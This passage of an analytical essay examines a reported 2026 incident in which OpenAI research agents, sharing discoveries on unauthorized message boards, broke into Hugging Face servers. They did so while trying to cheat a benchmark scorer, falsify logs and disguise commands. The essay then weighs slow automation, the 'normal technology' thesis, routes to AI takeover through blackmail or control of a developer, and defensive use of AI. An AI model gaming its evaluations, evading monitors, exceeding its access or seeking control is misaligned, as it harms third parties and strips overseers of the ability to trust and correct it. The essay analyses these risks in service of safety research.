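The message board also lets many agents use what one of them discovers. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a way into a system. The chance that at least one finds it is about 70%. The rest would go on failing without the board, but with it, hundreds of agents can use the discovery within hours, even though almost none of them could have made it themselves. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, regards this spontaneous cooperation as the main reason to worry about the incident, and thinks people are much worse at coordinating than AI systems.

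Sharing spreads errors just as quickly. Within about four hours, the agents found a cheat that would have worked on all their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would fail them if it detected how they had got the answers, so they spent days trying to work out how to fool it. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out that the check they feared did not exist.

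The attack was worthless as work, because the agents spent most of a week on a problem they didn't have. But Hugging Face still had intruders on its servers. Good judgement about what is worth doing is one of the main things employers pay for, and the attack needed very little of it.

The incident also exposes a gap in the argument from slow automation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt estimates that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. No employer could have replaced workers with the prototype, so no one could have seen the danger it posed by looking at employment figures.

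### What the agents were after

The attack shows that agents can do harm without a criminal behind them, but it is much weaker evidence of why they did it. The first reports said that the agents wanted the answers to the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, for instance, describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. But the investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick or tamper with it. Some agents did want solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted login details or computing infrastructure that they could share.

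All of these reasons fit an agent that is trying to pass a test with little regard for how. The test probably made cheating more likely. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* notes the report's estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task can only fail or cheat, and these agents already had instructions to hack something.

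Greenblatt also reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They tried to alter logs and disguise commands mostly to mislead the scorer. This may be only partly reassuring, because a falsified log also misleads any person who reads it, whatever the agent intended. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and the agent that had found the first login details rejected a plan to deceive people at Hugging Face.

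Other evidence fits the simple explanation less well. In a passage Clark quotes, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says that agents often wanted to help their "peers" or improve the "swarm" even when this did nothing for their own task. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. Perhaps they had adopted the group's aim in place of their own, or perhaps training had made helping the group a habit; the logs would look the same in either case.

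OpenAI restricted the investigators mainly to events between 7 and 13 July, although the agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. The investigators couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had about 1,300 transcripts and too little time to read them all, so they relied heavily on AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case, the AI's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. iTnews reports that the investigators could not rule out that the model was lying to them, though they found no specific evidence that it was.

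An agent's reasoning is the best record available of what led to an action, but it may leave out something that mattered, just as a person's explanation of their own behaviour may. An agent that wanted power for its own sake could describe each step as a way to pass the test, and its reasoning would then read the same as that of an agent that only wanted to pass.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written before the attack, found that agents routinely overreached or deceived, sometimes egregiously, to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack mostly fits that description, but on a far larger scale.

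Smaller tests also leave intent unclear. In 122 runs, the UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions, all of them in 10 runs (about 8%). We can't tell from these counts whether an agent misunderstood its limits, took a shortcut or pursued an aim of its own.

A developer who wants its agents never to exceed their authority needs the every-time rate, as does an employer who wants every invoice right, but the developer's L is much larger. If runs were independent and 92% of them stayed within bounds, the chance of ten clean runs in a row would be about 43%. So unreliability is no protection against a misaligned AI, and it is especially dangerous when the agent fails to respect its limits, even one time in twelve.

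### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for expecting slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which had enormous effects but took decades to spread. They also think fears of catastrophe rest on doubtful assumptions, but they don't argue that AI is safe because it is slow to take people's jobs.

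In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explicitly separate their economic argument from their safety argument. The economic argument is that better models won't by themselves remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first giving it human values, and that keeping control this way doesn't look especially hard. They write that the two arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

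Their economic argument weakens the case that slow automation shows AI is harmless. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing quickly, and they say that disappointment with a new model is no reason to agree with them. If they are right, little automation is likely whether or not the models are very capable, so it is weak evidence about what the models can do. In the earlier calculation, the 20% would rise towards 95%. It is inconsistent to argue that adoption is slow for reasons unrelated to ability and also treat slow adoption as proof that the models aren't capable.

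Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument relies on reliability in a different way. They argue that an AI system has to prove reliable in less important decisions long before an organization lets it make important ones. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get to run a factory. They also expect careless companies to do worse in the market, and cite Waymo, whose cautious approach to self-driving cars has done better than the more aggressive approach of Cruise, which lost its licence.

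This filter works on organizations that lose money when their systems fail. A thief doesn't test an agent on small crimes before using it for larger ones, and has no licence to lose, whereas Cruise did. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the filter stops criminals. They treat misuse as a separate problem and think that developers can do little about it by training models to refuse, because a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing. They therefore want most of the defences to be in spam filters, browsers and better-protected systems.

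The Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with the guide's view that the risks of AI arise when somebody deploys it rather than when somebody develops it, because the harm came from a prototype during testing. Letting hundreds of agents run with a path to the internet could be counted as a kind of deployment, but then deployment begins well before any customer has tested the system's reliability. The agents also took access to Hugging Face themselves, rather than being granted it on the basis of a good record.

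Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary security would have helped. They recommend giving a system only the access its task requires ("least privilege") and making its actions reversible and visible to people. An agent without internet access, for example, can't attack anyone online. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) likewise treats the attack as a "normal accident", a failure to be expected occasionally in a complicated system. On that view, the remedy is better engineering. But OpenAI already had sandboxes and good reasons to want them to work.

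They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk may turn out to be zero and research could show whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. The word doesn't indicate how large the risk is, and observations like the July attack should change our estimate of that. The attack makes catastrophic misalignment more plausible in one respect, since agents did cross boundaries in pursuit of a goal, but it leaves open whether any agent would try to hold on to power.

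The guide discusses one of several long replies to the essay, by Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast. A central question for Alexander is whether AI systems will soon improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limits on AI lie outside the systems, so self-improvement would not remove those limits. They feel he mostly talks past them, and he may feel the same about them.

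In a later reply in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't a reason to think the essay is false. The first commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI is Not Normal Technology* thought it largely repeated Alexander. The author agreed that the two overlapped a lot, but thought it useful to make some of the same points with another year's evidence.

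Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his criticism of language models, doubts that these models are very intelligent but worries about the harm that mediocre AI can do if many people use it. These views are consistent. For example, a phone number that an assistant invents is a bad answer, but it is enough to persuade a cautious buyer to pay a fraudster.

In their reliability study with Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user never intended. A firm that has good reason to trust such an agent to finish its tasks may make the mistake of trusting it with everything else. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want good reliability scores to be necessary, but not sufficient, for giving an agent more freedom.

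### Breaking things and running them

People often fear that AI systems could take control of a country or the world. Slow automation is better evidence about this risk than about the risk of theft or sabotage, because holding power requires running things. Whoever governs a city has to keep the water clean, pay the staff and get power lines repaired after a storm. An AI system that can't do these jobs for an employer can't do them for itself either.

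Suppose an AI system had to keep ten essential services going, and each had a 99% chance of getting through any given day without a serious failure. The chance that all ten would get through a month is about 5%. A saboteur would only have to break one service on one day to prevent a failure-free month.

As with the employer, the every-time rate overstates the reliability a ruler needs. Real governments survive power cuts and unpaid wages, sometimes for years, and many have governed badly and stayed in power. But a ruler who can't repair anything will eventually lose control, particularly if other people are trying to take it back.

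Rulers can make other people do work that they can't do themselves. An AI system that could steal secrets and damage networks might similarly blackmail engineers into running its computers, or threaten a government with further damage unless it cooperated. If this worked, AI agents could use disruption to gain control before they could do productive work reliably.

But such threats have to keep working. Suppose an AI system blackmails ten people, and each has a 1% chance per week of going to the police. The chance that none of them has done so after half a year is about 7%. Paying people would be safer than threatening them, and people who don't know whom they are working for have nothing to report. But paying and supervising staff for months without arousing suspicion also requires reliability.

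Disruption could also help by weakening rivals, because power is relative. An organization that works badly can still win if its opponents stop working altogether. This is most plausible when there are only two sides. If a system damages one of five competitors, the other four may gain more than the system does, and all five have a reason to unite against it. NotPetya did real damage to Ukraine's economy, but Ukraine did not change its political course.

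A human ally would make a bigger difference. A government or company already has people who can run things, so it needs an AI system only for the disruption. The argument that agents can't hold power because they can't do production is little reassurance here, because the ally's people do the production. In that case, the danger comes from a person's ambition, and the agents need only be good enough at the parts of the plan that allow for failure.

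Cotra sees a more direct route, in which a full AI takeover begins with a takeover of the AI company itself. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. In a passage Clark quotes, she says it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. According to 80,000 Hours, some of the agents later gained administrator access within OpenAI. An AI system that secretly controlled its developer's computers would not need to run the company, because the staff would go on maintaining the machines and paying for the electricity, as they did in July while the agents were at work.

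The most serious objection to the idea that control requires production is that a system could live off other people's production. Such a system would not need to run things, but it would need to stay unnoticed, and doing that for long also requires reliability. Hugging Face noticed the attack and reported it to the FBI before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI then deactivated the main model, and its agents could not prevent that. METR's June report suggests that discovery is likely for now, since the most advanced models still write out their reasoning on hard tasks, where monitoring can pick it up. But METR also found that the monitoring systems in use varied in quality, and that agents could fool or switch off some of them.

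"More than 50% of the way" measures progress, but it is easy to mistake for a probability of success. An agent that has completed 16 steps of a 32-step attack is halfway there, but if it gets each remaining step right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing is about 19%, and the later steps may well be harder. Cotra has read far more of the transcripts than her critics, and she says the agents' motives and abilities were both worse than she had expected. Still, the attack stopped at the point where the agents would have had to hold on to what they had taken.

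### When defenders can rely on AI

Defending a network is a job, so many of the obstacles that slow automation also slow defenders. Lohn notes that an organization may need permission to wipe an infected computer or even to adjust a spam filter, and that buying a new security tool can take a long time. A criminal can start using the same tool right away. When Hugging Face tried to defend itself in July, the safeguards on American AI models got in the way. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, reports that the company used an open Chinese model instead. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned of this problem, since a model that refuses to discuss attacks is little help to defenders.

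If obstacles like these hold back defenders more than attackers, slow automation may be a bad sign for security. It may mean that AI already works well enough for criminals but not yet well enough for their victims to trust it.

Greater reliability should narrow the gap between disruption and productive automation. Suppose a company's security agent makes 1,000 decisions a day about whether to disconnect a computer. If it gets 90% right, it makes 100 mistakes a day, and the company will soon switch it off. At 99.9%, it makes one. The same improvement barely helps a thief who needs only one success in ten attempts.

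Lohn expects reliable agents to help defenders work through long lists of repairs they lack the staff to make, and to give small organizations protection they could not otherwise afford. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from speed, because attackers are already fast while patches often take much longer to install than they should. But some of the delay has nothing to do with AI, since users tolerate only so many restarts. Large companies also already have teams of experts who check updates, so making updates much safer might take an agent better than those experts.

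Attackers who have had the least use for unreliable agents gain the most from reliable ones. A spy who has to stay hidden, or a saboteur whose target has no internet connection, needs an agent that can make good decisions alone. Lohn thinks such an agent might choose what to do after it reaches its target, based on what it finds there. So better agents could make it easier to defend against ordinary criminals but harder to defend against a few very capable states.

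The main point of *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, an essay by the computer security writer bulutmf, is that defenders don't have to wait for reliable models. But a defender who acts on an AI agent's wrong answer may disconnect the wrong machine or cause an outage. Staff who have seen this happen a few times stop listening to the agent even when it is right. People also forgive such mistakes more readily in a colleague than in a machine, so the agent has to be better than the person it replaces.

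The essay proposes building a system around the model that limits the losses from its mistakes. The model can suggest any number of explanations and responses, but other software checks them against the company's own records, limits how many machines one action can affect, and can undo the action. This lowers L in the employer's formula. If a correct disconnection is worth $50 and a mistaken one costs $950, the agent has to be right 95% of the time. If the company can reverse a mistake within minutes, at a cost of $50, the agent has to be right only half the time, which gives the company much of the attacker's tolerance for failure without a better model.

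An AI agent in Google's Big Sleep project found a real vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program, and testing software and human reviewers checked its claims. The model could be wrong many times because the checks would filter out its wrong claims.

This approach has drawbacks. The checks take time to build, some actions can't be undone, and an attacker may try to manipulate the defending agent, which has more access than the attacker does. But defenders own the network, which gives them advantages that attackers usually lack. They can see what happens on it, test an action before taking it, and find out afterwards whether the agent was right. The essay concludes that AI will help attackers first, but need not help them more than it helps defenders if defenders use these advantages to build a reliable system around an unreliable model.
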